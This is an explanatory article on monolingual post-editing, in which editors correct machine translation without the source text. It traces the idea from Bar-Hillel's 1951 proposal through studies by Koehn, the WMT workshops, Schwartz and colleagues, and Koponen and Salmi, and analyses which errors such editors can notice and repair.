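# Monolingual post-editing: correcting machine translation without the source text

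## What monolingual post-editing is and why it was tried

Monolingual post-editing is the correction of machine-translated text by someone who works without the original. The editor reads the language of the translation well and rewrites the text until it makes sense and reads properly. In ordinary post-editing, now routine for many translators, the editor compares the translation with the original. O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, calls post-editing a bilingual task because the translator has to understand both the original sentence and the program's proposal before fixing anything. A monolingual post-editor does not have to understand the original. Most of the controlled studies of monolingual post-editing date from 2010 to 2016, when translation programs were much worse than they are now.

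Suppose a German hospital note contains the (invented) sentence *Der Arzt hat dem Patienten die Tabletten nicht verschrieben*, which is the source text. A translation program turns it into *The doctor has the patient the tablets prescribed*. This is raw output, meaning machine translation that nobody has edited yet. An English speaker who sees only this output notices the wrong word order and changes it to *The doctor prescribed the patient the tablets*. This target text, a translation in the reader's language, is good English but means the opposite of the German, because the program dropped *nicht* ("not"). A bilingual post-editor, who has the German and can read it, would have written *The doctor did not prescribe the patient the tablets*.

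The scrambled word order is a surface error, visible in the target text alone, like a misspelling or a wrong ending. The missing "not" is a content error, a departure from the source's meaning, and nothing in the edited sentence shows it. A careful editor might have become suspicious if the note had gone on to say that the patient went home without medication. Many researchers therefore score fluency and adequacy separately. Fluency is how far a text reads as correct, natural language. Adequacy, which some studies call fidelity, is how far it conveys the meaning of the source. The edited sentence about the tablets would score high on fluency and low on adequacy. To judge adequacy, evaluators need either the source or a reference translation, which is a human translation they trust.

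### One name for different handicaps

The term "monolingual post-editing" covers several situations. *On the correctness of machine translation* (Koponen and Salmi, 2015) describes the monolingual editor as someone who either has no access to the source text or does not speak its language. *Monolingual post-editing* (Nitzke, 2016) defines the task by the absence of the source text and mentions that some authors call it blind post-editing.

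In a 2010 study by Philipp Koehn, the editors could see the source text, but it was in Arabic or Chinese and they could not read the script. Nitzke notes that they could get little from it beyond some numbers and punctuation. Koponen and Salmi instead withheld the source from 48 translation students, all native speakers of Finnish, who edited machine translations of two English newspaper articles. The students could presumably have read the originals, which had already served as reading-comprehension tests in Finnish school-leaving examinations. Nitzke analysed 24 people, half professional translators and half translation students, who edited German output without the English source and, in the same experiment, translated other English texts from scratch.

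Experiments that hide the source text from translators probably overstate how well people who cannot read the source language would do. A Finnish translator who knows English can sometimes recognise a nonsensical phrase as an English idiom translated word for word, and so work out what it means. Translators also have practice in spotting translation errors. The only advantage of monolingual editors who are shown the source is that they can see its numerals.

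Some editors have the source text but only partly understand it. Koponen (2016), in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, points out that in Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien's 2013 experiment on forum posts, the editors were volunteers with varying language skills. When such editors have the source, they are nominally doing bilingual post-editing. If it helps them less than expected, the reason may be that the source adds little, or that they could not make much use of it.

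### Why the errors look different from system to system

What a monolingual editor can do also depends on the kind of system that produced the raw output. Rule-based systems use handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules. When no rule fits, or the wrong one applies, the output tends to be stiff and over-literal, with odd word choices and wrong forms. Statistical machine translation, dominant until about 2016, builds each sentence from phrases whose translations it has learned from large collections of translated text. The pieces often fit together badly, with endings that disagree, phrases in the wrong place or missing words. Finnish, which puts much of its grammar into word endings, has been particularly hard for statistical systems.

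Koponen and Salmi judged 120 sentences of raw output from two systems, Google's statistical one and a rule-based one from Sunda Systems. The meaning was wrong in 90 sentences, and 87 of those also contained language errors, so only three were correct Finnish that conveyed the wrong meaning. An editor working on text like this has plenty of warning that something is wrong, even if the language errors don't show what the sentence should mean.

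Neural machine translation generates the whole sentence with a neural network trained on translated text. The large language models that many people now use for translation belong in this category too. The network chooses each word to fit both the source and the words already written, so the output is usually grammatical and idiomatic even where the meaning is wrong. A neural system would almost certainly translate the sentence about the tablets correctly. But if it did lose the "not", it would produce the fluent sentence *The doctor prescribed the patient the tablets*, with no clumsy word order to alert the editor. O'Brien credits neural systems with making raw output much more useful to translators, but she has in mind translators who can check it against the source.

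### Scarce bilinguals, from 1933 to 1960

The oldest reason for trying monolingual post-editing is that people who know both languages well are hard to find. In 1933 Petr Troyanskii obtained a patent in Moscow for a machine that would select and print words during translation. In his scheme, as Hutchins describes it in *The precursors and the pioneers*, a person who knew only the source language would first reduce the text to base forms and grammatical symbols. The machine would replace these with their equivalents in the target language, and someone who knew only that language would turn the result into ordinary prose. Soviet scientists showed no interest, and the proposal had no direct influence on later work.

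Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), arrived at a similar division of labour. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1951) argued that accurate translation would need a human partner for the machine, and that this partner should have to know only one of the two languages, because expert translators were the bottleneck. He considered this perhaps the most important point in deciding how to divide the work. He called the person who knows the target language a "post-editor" and the person who knows both languages a "bilingual editor". His post-editor was therefore monolingual by definition, nearly the reverse of O'Brien's usage seventy years later.

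In Bar-Hillel's scheme, the machine would print columns of alternative translations, and the post-editor would pick one from each instead of correcting sentences. For the German *Leistungsfähigkeit*, the choices might be "capacity", "efficiency", "ability to perform" and "productive power". If each word has only two possible translations, a sentence of 25 words has 2<sup>25</sup> possible renderings, more than 33 million. According to Bar-Hillel, this prospect had made Erwin Reifler, a professor of Chinese at the University of Washington, despair of the post-editor and turn to a human who would prepare the source text instead. Bar-Hillel thought the figure misleading. A study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had found that two neighbouring words on either side bring the ambiguity of a word close to its minimum, so an editor never has to survey all the combinations.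 He claimed to have shown by experiment that the job was rather easy, provided that the machine had already dealt with the grammar and the word order. In support, he printed one sample sentence from a hypothetical machine, which readers could try for themselves.

Output from actual experiments was harder to read. Hutchins reproduces a specimen from Andrew Booth and Richard Richens, who worked on word-for-word dictionary translation in Britain. A French sentence whose opening means "It is not surprising to find" came out as "v not is not/step astonish v of establish". The *v* marks a French word that the dictionary left untranslated, and "step" is the other meaning of *pas*. Booth presented samples of this work at the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952. Reifler (1952), in *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation*, reported that some of the linguists there told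 him privately that they could make no sense of the samples. He also worried that the time an editor spent working out the meaning would cancel the gain from the machine. He shared the hope behind the scheme, but in *Mechanical Translation with a Pre-editor and Writing for Mechanical Translation* (1952) he described the ideal as "a monoglot on each side of the assembly line" and judged it unattainable.

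RAND came closest to employing such an editor, on Russian papers in physics and mathematics. Edmundson and Hays (1958), in *Research Methodology for Machine Translation*, required the post-editor to know English grammar and the subject matter, but not Russian. The editor worked on a printed list that gave, for each Russian word, a main English equivalent, some alternatives, and a code for its grammatical form. They chose an equivalent or wrote in a new one, then marked corrections to endings, prepositions and word order. Koponen writes that editors under this scheme did not even need to see the source text. This is a slight overstatement, since the list had a column for the Russian words and the editor also had to note which words in the Russian sentence depended on which. The researchers wanted these notes as data for improving the program. Hays (1960), in *Linguistic Research at the RAND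 Corporation*, concluded that post-editing had to include a description of the Russian sentence's structure, because an editor who only polished the English left too much work for the analysts.

In 1966 the American committee ALPAC found that post-editing was not worth the effort compared with human translation, and interest in the United States declined.

### Reasons for trying it again

When researchers returned to the idea, their concern about the scarcity of bilinguals had become largely a concern about money. Koponen lists the lower cost of hiring monolingual editors among the motives. In 2014, Schwartz and colleagues proposed that monolingual editors, preferably experts in the subject, finish the sentences they can handle and pass the difficult ones to bilingual translators. Bar-Hillel had imagined a similar arrangement, in which a bilingual chemist working with "unilingual associates"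 would get through fifty Russian papers in the time the chemist would need to translate one alone.

Nitzke is skeptical of this plan because nobody knows whether the monolingual editor's sentences are right until a bilingual has checked them against the source, which also takes time. A bilingual who receives only the hard sentences may lack the context needed to translate them, and a text edited by several people loses consistency of style. Nitzke also doubts that a subject expert is cheaper than a translator who knows the field. That depends largely on the expert. Hiring a physicist to edit translations is expensive, but a physicist who wants to read the paper anyway may be willing to do it for free.

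In other settings the realistic alternative is no translation at all. After a disaster, messages may arrive in a language that few of the rescuers read. In 2011, Hu and colleagues tried monolingual editing on Haitian Creole text messages sent after the 2010 earthquake, and treated adequacy as more important than fluency. Posts on user forums are less urgent. Hardly anyone will pay a professional to translate them, but a reader with the same technical problem may want the answer badly enough to accept awkward prose. The European project ACCEPT looked at whether forum users could do the editing themselves.

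A low standard of prose does not make the job safe for a monolingual editor, however. The translation industry distinguishes full post-editing, which aims at the quality of a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only at a comprehensible text. The guidelines that O'Brien reproduces from the industry body TAUS let the light post-editor ignore style but still require a translation that is correct in meaning, with nothing accidentally added or left out. Light post-editing therefore still demands accuracy that a monolingual editor cannot check, while no longer requiring the good style that he or she can best supply.

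Some researchers used monolingual post-editing to measure how much meaning the raw output conveyed, not to save labour. They reasoned that if an editor could turn the output into a correct translation without seeing the source, the output must have conveyed the meaning, however badly it was worded. Koehn used monolingual editors partly for this purpose, as did the organisers of an evaluation campaign for translation systems in the same year. Hans Krings had already compared editing with and without the source in experiments that he published in English in 2001. Koponen and Salmi withheld the English articles for the same reason, because if the students had seen them, their success would not have shown how much the Finnish output conveyed. The test has a weakness, because editors who understand the subject may write down what must be true, whether or not the program conveyed it.

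## How often editors without the source produce a correct translation

In 2010, ten students at the University of Edinburgh edited machine translations of eight Arabic and Chinese news stories without knowing either language. On average, they got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese ones right, while professionals got 61% and 66% right on the same stories. Despite these averages, Koehn (2010) concluded in *Enabling Monolingual Translators* that someone who writes English well and understands the subject may do as well as a professional translator.

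### Ten students and eight stories

The stories came from the 2008 evaluation of translation programs by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Four were in Arabic and four in Chinese, each 6 to 11 sentences long, with 67 sentences in all. Koehn translated them with statistical systems close to the best of the time, trained on 9.3 million Arabic and 2 million Chinese sentences paired with English versions. Each student edited all eight stories. For half of them, the student saw only the raw output and the source sentence, in a script the student couldn't read. For the other half, the software also suggested translations of individual phrases, which made no difference with Arabic and seemed to help slightly with Chinese. The students edited about 500 words an hour, roughly the pace of a slow professional translator.

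The NIST material included four professional English translations of every story. Koehn used one as the reference and had the other three judged alongside the students' translations. His judges could not read Arabic or Chinese, so they compared each sentence with the reference, shown with two sentences of context on either side. They marked each sentence either correct or incorrect. A correct sentence had to be fluent English and mean the same as the reference in its context.

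This standard is hard to meet for long sentences, and the sentences in these stories averaged more than thirty words. If each sentence has ten phrases and an editor gets 90% of phrases right, with errors falling at random, only about 35% of the sentences will be free of errors (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35). A student who scored 35% may therefore have conveyed most of what the story said. The score doesn't prove this, however, because a sentence gets a "no" whether it has one clumsy phrase or a reversed meaning.

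When students had only the raw machine output, their accuracy fell steeply with sentence length in both Arabic and Chinese. For Arabic, they got 56% of sentences of up to 15 words right, 41% of those with 16 to 30 words and 27% of longer ones. For Chinese, the figures were 48%, 25% and 17%. Koehn reported no consistent effect of length, however, because the pattern disappeared when the software offered phrase translations for Chinese.

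The students' scores varied widely. On Chinese, the weakest student got 12% of the sentences right and the best got 50%. On Arabic, the range was 23% to 50%. Only one student reached 50% in both languages, and another scored 50% on Arabic but 26% on Chinese.

The stories differed just as much. The table gives the percentage of correct sentences for each story, counting only the students who worked from raw output without suggestions.

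| Story | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese: inspectors for North Korea's reactors | 76% | 32% |
| Chinese: deadly rains in western India | 70% | 39% |
| Chinese: genes and irregular heartbeat | 61% | 19% |
| Chinese: an American goalkeeper's retirement | 64% | 12% |
| Arabic: arrests and a suspicious car in Britain | 60% | 10% |
| Arabic: a withdrawn UN report on the Sahara | 57% | 34% |
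| Arabic: calls for Pakistan's president to resign | 72% | 45% |
| Arabic: Iraqi forces and the security handover | 50% | 45% |

The automatic score of the raw output did not reliably predict how well the students would correct a story. BLEU, the usual automatic measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. The students got 10% of the British car story right, although its raw output had a BLEU score of 43.6, and 39% of the story about the Indian rains, whose raw output scored only 24.8. Koehn found a mild correlation between BLEU and correctness across the eight stories, and took the differences between stories as a hint that knowledge of the subject matters. Reports of floods are much alike, so a reader can perhaps reconstruct one from a few words. But Koehn did not measure what the students knew, so the role of subject knowledge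 is still a guess.

### Whether a monolingual editor can match a professional

Koehn's claim that a good monolingual editor may equal a professional rests mainly on the Arabic stories. Three students scored 48%, 50% and 50% on them, while the weakest of the three professionals scored 49% and the other two scored 67%. On Chinese, the best student scored 50%, well below the weakest professional's 65%. Comparing the best three of ten students with the worst of three professionals also favours the students, since luck probably helped raise those students' scores and lower that professional's.

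Koehn warned that the confidence intervals were wide, at about 10 percentage points either way for most individual scores, and the true margin is probably larger. A margin of about 10 points implies roughly 70 to 100 judgements per student in each language, but each student translated only 33 or 34 sentences per language. Koehn therefore seems to have counted several judges' verdicts on one sentence as separate observations, although such verdicts tend to agree. If each sentence counts only once, a score of 50% on 34 sentences has a margin of about 17 points. The student who scored 50% could then plausibly have been as good as the best professionals or much worse than the weakest.

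Students and professionals came closest on the story about Iraqi forces, where the students scored 45% and the professionals 50%. The students had also scored 45% on the Pakistani story, so the gap narrowed only because the professionals dropped from 72%. The small gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that students can match professionals.

Koehn asked why professionals failed a third of the time but only partly explained it. Some of their mistakes were real, such as giving a rainfall figure in centimetres instead of millimetres. But all three judges who saw one professional's headline about the Indian rains rejected it, and its only visible fault was that its wording differed from the reference. The judges could not read the source, so they could check a different wording only against the reference.

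If the professionals' translations had all been correct, and the judges had rejected correct student sentences at the same rate, the students' true scores would have been about 57% on Arabic (35 divided by 61) and 42% on Chinese (28 divided by 66). These estimates favor the students, because some of the professionals' sentences were wrong, but they still put the average student far behind the professionals.

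Koehn's lecture slides *Computer Aided Translation* (2012) suggest that the judges' ignorance of Arabic and Chinese was not the only reason for their harshness. In another experiment, ten Edinburgh students who knew both French and English translated French news stories, some from scratch and some with various kinds of help. This time the judges were bilingual and had the source, yet they accepted only about half of the translations, and 47% of those made without help. Koehn thought the judges too harsh, and noticed that people shown several translations of one sentence tend to reject about half of them. If judges mark translations relative to one another, the 61% and the 35% both depend on which other translations a judge saw, and the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone.

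In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), evaluators who saw the translation in context but not the source assessed systems, singly or in pairs, and reached results comparable to those of bilingual evaluators. This offers only limited support for Koehn's sentence-by-sentence verdicts, because an evaluator can misjudge many individual sentences and still rank two systems correctly.

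### Editing as a way to grade translation programs

Koehn adapted his judging tool from the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, an annual contest in which research groups run their programs on the same news articles. In 2009 its organisers tried using monolingual post-editing to evaluate the programs (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2009, *Findings of the 2009 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*). The contest covered translation between English and five other languages (German, Spanish, French, Czech and Hungarian). More than 160 people helped with the evaluation, mostly contestants and volunteers. Some of the editors probably knew the source language, so the task was monolingual only in the sense that they could not see the source text.

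Editors saw one machine-translated sentence at a time, without the surrounding sentences, and either made it as fluent as possible, marked it as needing no correction, or gave up. In one example, "alterations sleep" became "sleep disorders" and "pee in bed" became "bedwetting". No editor saw two programs' translations of the same sentence, because one might have helped them correct the other. Halfway through the evaluation, after collecting 8,655 edits, the organisers switched to judging them. The judges saw both the source and the reference translation, and decided whether each edited sentence was fully fluent and had the same meaning as the reference. Sentences that editors had given up on as incomprehensible also counted towards a program's score.

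For the best programs, the judges accepted around 50% of the edited sentences in French-English, German-English, English-French, English-German and English-Spanish. They accepted about 40% in Spanish-English, 30% in English-Czech, and 20% in Czech-English and Hungarian-English. For the worst program, in German-English, they accepted 3%. Callison-Burch and colleagues believed that these figures underestimated how understandable the programs' output was, because editing a sentence without its context is hard.

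The organisers also mixed the reference translations in with the machine output, so editors worked on those too. Judges accepted between 69% and 98% of the edited references, depending on the language pair. The rest were rejected either because an editor had made the translation worse or because a judge was too strict. This is an easier test than the one Koehn's professionals faced, since an edited reference starts out identical to the text the judge compares it with.

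The judges were only moderately consistent. Two judges who saw the same edited sentence gave the same verdict 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When a judge saw a sentence twice, the second verdict matched the first 87% of the time. One verdict is therefore weak evidence about a sentence, although the average over thousands of verdicts is more stable.

The task did not rank programs well. For the official ranking, people compared several programs' unedited translations of the same sentence side by side. The task's rank correlation with the official ranking, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed, was 0.94 for English-Czech, 0.02 for English-French and −0.6 for English-Spanish. The small number of sentences, as few as 23 per program for English-French, was part of the problem. Callison-Burch and colleagues advised readers to use the scores to judge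 how good machine translation was for each language pair, not to compare programs.

The following year the organisers showed each editor five consecutive sentences from the same program, so that one sentence could help to explain another. They collected 7,255 edited sentences in eight language pairs, this time without Hungarian, and 6,905 verdicts. *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and Metrics* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2010) reports some high scores based on very few sentences. One German-English program reached 80% on ten sentences, and the best Czech-English score, 60%, came from only five. Among programs with at least 50 verdicts, the best scored 71% for Spanish-English, 62% for English-German, 51% for French-English and 32% for Czech-English.

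Some of these scores are higher than those of 2009, but it is hard to know why, because the programs had changed and the editors now had context. Judges also accepted more of the edited references than the year before in all eight language pairs, at rates of 83% to 100%. Better programs cannot explain that rise, since the references were human translations in both years. Context may have kept the editors from spoiling good sentences, or the judges may have been more lenient. The organisers still called the method experimental.

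### Three thousand Russian sentences

*Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting* (Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger study that came out of the 2014 workshop. The team entered a statistical system in the Russian-to-English contest on behalf of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Eight native English speakers then edited its output for the entire test set of 3,003 sentences in 175 news documents, with one editor per document. Seven knew no Russian, and the eighth could read the alphabet and had a small vocabulary from two semesters of study some years earlier. The editors also saw each Russian sentence, with links from its words to the English ones, which helped them correct the word order.

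Several editors estimated that they finished about four documents an hour, though nobody timed them. For documents of average length, that is about 1,400 Russian words an hour, nearly three times the pace of Koehn's students.

The judge, who also knew no Russian, accepted 1,916 of the 3,003 edited sentences, or 63.8%. Individual editors scored between 44.8% and 72.0%. The overall figure is almost double Koehn's 35% for Arabic, but the two studies used slightly different standards. Like Koehn, Schwartz and colleagues asked for a yes or no against a reference, but they did not fail a sentence for misspelling a Russian name. Koehn had found that names were a severe problem for his students.

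A more serious weakness is that one person judged all 3,003 sentences, including 950 that they had edited themselves. The judge accepted 72.0% of these, the highest rate for any editor, and 60.0% of the other seven editors' sentences. The judge may have been the best editor or had easier documents, but people also tend to find their own sentences clear.

The team had two bilingual judges check those 950 sentences against both the Russian and the reference. On their scale, 2 meant nonsense, 8 most of the meaning, 10 all of it, and 12 a translation better than the reference. The judges gave 63% of the sentences a 10 or 12, and 87.8% an 8 or higher. According to the paper's introduction, monolingual editors can convey all or most of the meaning in "up to" 87.8% of sentences. That figure covers only the editor with the highest score, because the team ran out of time to have the other seven editors'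 work checked this way.

Using the reference and a strict yes-or-no standard, the monolingual judge accepted 684 of these 950 sentences and rejected 266. Bilingual judges, who could read the source, found the full meaning in 516 of the accepted sentences and most of it in another 146. The remaining 22 had major misunderstandings, many small mistakes or worse. The bilinguals also found the full meaning in 83 of the rejected sentences. The monolingual judge was therefore too harsh on 83 sentences and too lenient on 168. Some of the leniency may come from judging one's own work, which is not a concern with Koehn's judges.

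Neither Koehn nor Schwartz and colleagues had people judge the raw output, so how many of the correct sentences were already correct before editing cannot be known. The 63.8% therefore measures the program and the editors together. For the Russian output, the only before-and-after comparison is BLEU, which rose from 31.5 to 33.0 with editing. Schwartz and colleagues presented this on a conference poster as evidence of the editors' positive impact. The gain shows that the edited text shared slightly more wording with the reference, but an editor can correct a sentence's meaning without bringing its wording closer to the reference.

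### Sentences that began in English

Several editors in the Russian study said they could tell which documents were originally English because these were much easier to edit. Some of the documents were originally English, because the workshop's organisers build a test set by collecting news articles in different languages and paying professionals to translate them into the others. For these documents, the program was translating a Russian translation back into English.

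After the organisers released the original language of each sentence, Schwartz, in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, sorted the judge's verdicts by that language. The judge had accepted 71% of the sentences first written in English and 57% of those first written in Russian. Seven of the eight editors did worse on the Russian ones. The editor who had studied some Russian had the largest gap, with 72% accepted for English and 43% for Russian.

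Schwartz suggests this is because a Russian translation of an English article may keep much of the English word order, whereas a Russian journalist writes more idiomatically. Statistical systems were known to be weak at putting phrases in the right order. When the Russian already followed English order, the program could translate it piece by piece and produce something close to the original. English articles probably also dealt more often with people and institutions the editors knew, which made garbled sentences easier to guess. Neither advantage exists in real use, since nobody needs to translate an English article back from Russian. The 57% is therefore the better estimate of what these editors could do with Russian news, and the 63.8% is inflated because about half of the test set was originally English.

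The gap comes from sorting existing data, not from a controlled comparison, so the two groups of documents may have differed in difficulty for other reasons. It also does not appear in the BLEU scores, which for most of the editors were higher on the Russian articles, in two cases by more than 5 points. Schwartz called the results partially contradictory. One possible reason is that the reference for an English article is the journalist's own text, while the reference for a Russian article is a translator's English. The translator may follow the Russian phrasing much as the program does, so the reference may share more wording with the program's output. This would have affected the judge less, because the judge compared meaning rather than wording.

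The earlier workshops had the same problem in a different proportion. Of the 136 articles collected for 2009, 21 were originally English, 20 were originally French, and the other 95 came from five other languages. Most of the "French" in the French-English task was therefore translated. It is unknown whether French translated from Czech or Italian is also easier to turn into English than native French, but the 50% for that task clearly does not measure how well people could edit translations of ordinary French journalism. Koehn's stories seem to be free of this flaw, since all four English versions of each were translations. Some of the gap between his students' 35% and the Russian study's 63.8% therefore comes from the choice of texts, not from progress in translation programs between 2010 and 2014.

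## Which errors can be noticed and which can be repaired

Percentages of correct sentences do not explain why editors got the others wrong. To correct an error without the source, an editor has to notice the error and then recover the meaning that the translation program lost. Editors can often do the first but have no way of doing the second.

Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, illustrate the difference with two faulty sentences. In *he drink the coffee*, the missing ending is obvious, and so is the correction if the surrounding text is about a man and in the present tense. They call this a mechanical error, one that an editor can routinely fix without the source. *Helen Monica helps* is just as obviously faulty, but the words don't show who helps whom. They call this a transfer error, because only the source can settle it. The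 missing "not" in the sentence about the tablets is different, because an editor who reads only the English has no reason to suspect an error.

An editor may notice an error and recover the meaning, notice it but fail to recover the meaning, or not notice it at all. The grammatical type of the error does not determine which of these happens. The meaning of a missing word often cannot be recovered, but Lacruz and colleagues point out that *fish chips*, in a text about food, can only be *fish and chips*.

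Transfer errors seem to take more thought to correct, even when the editor has the source. Lacruz and colleagues asked five students on a master's course in Spanish translation to edit machine translations of Spanish TED talks, and used the number of pauses per word as a sign of mental effort. Transfer errors predicted the pauses better than mechanical errors did. Five students are too few to be conclusive, but it makes sense that people would slow down where they have to go back to the Spanish. An editor without the source pauses at the same place but can't check the Spanish.

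### What 48 students did with 1,444 sentences

Koponen and Salmi provide the most detailed evidence on recovery, because they scored meaning separately from language. Each of their 48 students received one program's Finnish translation of either an *Economist* article about how people use telecommunications or a *Time* article about a new insect species in Britain. The students had to make the translation fluent and comprehensible, but could also mark a sentence "nothing to correct" or "unintelligible". Thirteen of them majored in English and most of the others in French, German, Italian or Spanish. Between 11 and 13 students worked on each translation, so the 120 machine-translated sentences produced 1,444 cases.

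Koponen and Salmi compared every edited sentence with the English source. They judged the sentences separately, agreed on 65% to 70% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. Of the 1,036 sentences the students had edited, 306 (29.5%) were correct in both meaning and Finnish. Another 210 had the right meaning but still had errors in the Finnish, so 49.8% had the right meaning overall.

That figure leaves out the sentences students gave up on and includes sentences whose meaning was right before editing. The table sorts the cases by whether the raw output had the right meaning. The totals and the percentages that follow are calculated from Koponen and Salmi's counts.

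| What the student did | Raw meaning right | Raw meaning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edited it, and the meaning was then right | 213 | 303 |
| Edited it, and the meaning was then wrong | 60 | 460 |
| Marked it "nothing to correct" | 57 | 9 |
| Marked it "unintelligible" | 21 | 310 |
| Total | 351 | 1,082 |

In the remaining 11 cases, the student neither edited the sentence nor marked it.

When students edited a sentence whose meaning was wrong, they repaired it in 303 of 763 cases (40%). When they edited a sentence whose meaning was right, they damaged it in 60 of 273 cases (22%). If "unintelligible" counts as a failure, as it does for Koponen and Salmi, 573 of the 1,444 cases (about 40%) ended with the right meaning. The raw output had the right meaning in 351 cases (24%), so editing raised that share by roughly 15 percentage points.

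Koponen and Salmi describe their 29.5% as comparable to earlier results, including Koehn's range of 26% to 35%. The comparison favours the Finnish students, because Koehn's percentages cover all the sentences in his stories and the 29.5% covers only those the students chose to edit. With the unedited sentences included, 338 of the 1,444 cases (23%) were fully correct.

A repair rate means little without a damage rate, because editors also introduce errors into correct sentences. In 65 cases, the student received a sentence that was already fully correct. Students left 32 of these alone, gave up on three and edited 30, and in eight of the 30 they changed the meaning to a wrong one. An editor without the source cannot confirm that a sentence is right, and these students had good reason to be suspicious, since only six of the 120 raw sentences were fully correct. The same suspicion would do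 more harm with a better program. At the Finnish rates of repair and damage, editing would do more harm than good once about 64% of the sentences that an editor changed had been right to begin with. In this study the share was 26%. The rates would probably change with a better program, because editors who trusted it more would leave more sentences alone.

The counts are less informative about noticing. Students passed only nine of the 1,082 wrong sentences as needing no correction, so they nearly always saw that something was wrong. This is unsurprising because almost all of these sentences also contained bad Finnish. Students gave up on 310 (29%), having noticed a problem but judged that they could not recover the meaning. The 460 sentences they edited without success are harder to classify. A student may have noticed the content error and guessed wrongly, or may have corrected a word ending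 without suspecting that the content was also wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the individual sentences.

### Errors that the students repaired

One sentence in the insect article was about a spider that had turned out to be quite common in the Canary Islands. The statistical system put the Finnish adjective for "common" in the plural, and 11 of the 12 students got the sentence right. The word was correct, and only one form of it fitted the sentence.

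All 12 students recovered the meaning of a sentence with five errors when the story was familiar. The telecommunications article told how workers at a food-processing factory near Geneva revolted when the director tried to ban mobile phones from the factory floor. The rule-based system left "food-processing" in English with a question mark after it, used too formal a phrase for the director's giving in, and worded the ban as if phones could enter the factory by themselves. General knowledge was enough to work out what the ban meant, but a reader with no English would not have understood "food-processing".

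A sentence about naming insects shows how much repair depends on the surrounding words. The English described scientists who want to give a new species "a proper name – that is to say, a Latin one". The rule-based system made three errors. It translated "proper name" as the Finnish grammatical term for a proper noun, gave the word for "Latin" an ending that disconnected it from the rest of the sentence, and misspelled the ending on a scientist's name. Ten of 11 students repaired the sentence, probably because they knew that species have Latin names. That knowledge was of little use with the statistical system's version, which had 11 errors and made it hard to tell who was naming what. Only one of 12 students repaired it, seven tried and failed, and four did not edit it. The words were still in the right order, but seven had the wrong endings, "like" was missing, and "trying" had become "they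 try". Koponen and Salmi suspect that the wrong verb form and the missing "like" did the most harm, because they hid how the other words were related.

The same pattern appeared across the articles. On 15 sentences, all or all but one of the students in a group succeeded. The program had translated four of these correctly, and the other 11 averaged 13 words and 2.6 errors, mostly wrong endings, typing errors and words in the wrong style. On 31 others, at most one student succeeded. These averaged 24 words and 7.6 errors, mainly wrong or missing words, so they may have been harder because of their length, the number of errors or the type of error. Koponen and Salmi analysed only these easiest and hardest sentences in detail, and did not calculate a repair rate for each type of error.

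On the remaining 74 sentences, some students succeeded and others failed with the same raw output, so whether an editor can recover the meaning depends on the editor as well as the error. The best student got 26 of 32 sentences right and the worst got four of 28, though they edited different articles translated by the same statistical system.

Students also left errors they knew how to fix. The English title "Ms" stayed in the Finnish text, and some students changed one word without adjusting the words that had to agree with it. They were all native speakers, so missing information can't explain these errors. Many wrote in their study journals that the number of errors made the editing cumbersome and that they would not be happy with such work. Growing tiredness does not seem to have been the cause, since a sentence's position in the article did not correlate with success. Koehn noticed similar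 carelessness among his students in Edinburgh, one of whom wrote "The western region of india heavy rain killed 43 people", which includes all the facts but is ungrammatical.

### Errors that left too little to work with

The insect article mentioned a period of "a decade and a half". The rule-based system treated "and a half" as the idiom in "that was a party and a half" and translated the phrase as "quite a decade". Nine of the 11 students edited the sentence, some by deleting "quite a", but none guessed that the period was fifteen years. Of the other two, one marked the sentence unintelligible and one found nothing to correct.

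The odd phrase "quite a decade" was the only sign that the translation had lost five years. A student corrected the surface error by deleting "quite a", which made the content error invisible. The next reader would have no reason to doubt the ordinary "decade" that remained, whereas the odd wording of the raw sentence would at least have been a warning.

A sentence can contain one error that readers notice and another that they miss. In the telecommunications article, one English sentence reported a researcher's finding that people who can phone as much as they like for little or no money do not make noticeably more or longer calls. The rule-based system dropped ten words and mistranslated three, leaving roughly "even when people are called, does not increase significantly". A Finnish reader sees at once that the verb has no subject, and seven of the 12 students marked the sentence unintelligible.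 The other five tried to repair it and failed. None of the five changed "people are called", because it was plausible in a sentence about telephones and nothing suggested that the English was about what the calls cost.

Students who noticed a problem but could not solve it sometimes invented a solution. In the insect article, the scientist Barclay was not convinced that climate change was responsible for Britain's new inhabitants, the insects. The statistical system dropped "new" and gave "inhabitants" the wrong ending, producing a grammatical but nonsensical Finnish sentence in which Barclay doubted whether climate change was accountable to Britain's inhabitants. Six of the 12 students gave up and one got it right. One student wrongly wrote that climate change was responsible for the *concerns* of Britain's inhabitants. Another wrote that Barclay was not convinced that Britain's inhabitants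 were responsible for climate change, which is good Finnish and believable, but a different claim. This student had relied on general knowledge, as others had with the Latin names, but here the most familiar idea was wrong.

Koehn's students had the same trouble with names. A Chinese news story quoted someone called Johndroe. Koehn's system had no component for converting foreign names back into the Latin alphabet, and it produced "Strong zhuo", apparently translating the first Chinese character as an ordinary word. The students called the man Strong Zhuo or Qiang Zhuo. A reader can tell that "Strong zhuo" is probably not a name, but can't recover "Johndroe" without outside knowledge of who was speaking. "Qiang Zhuo" is more dangerous because it looks like a real Chinese name, which hides the loss of the speaker's name.

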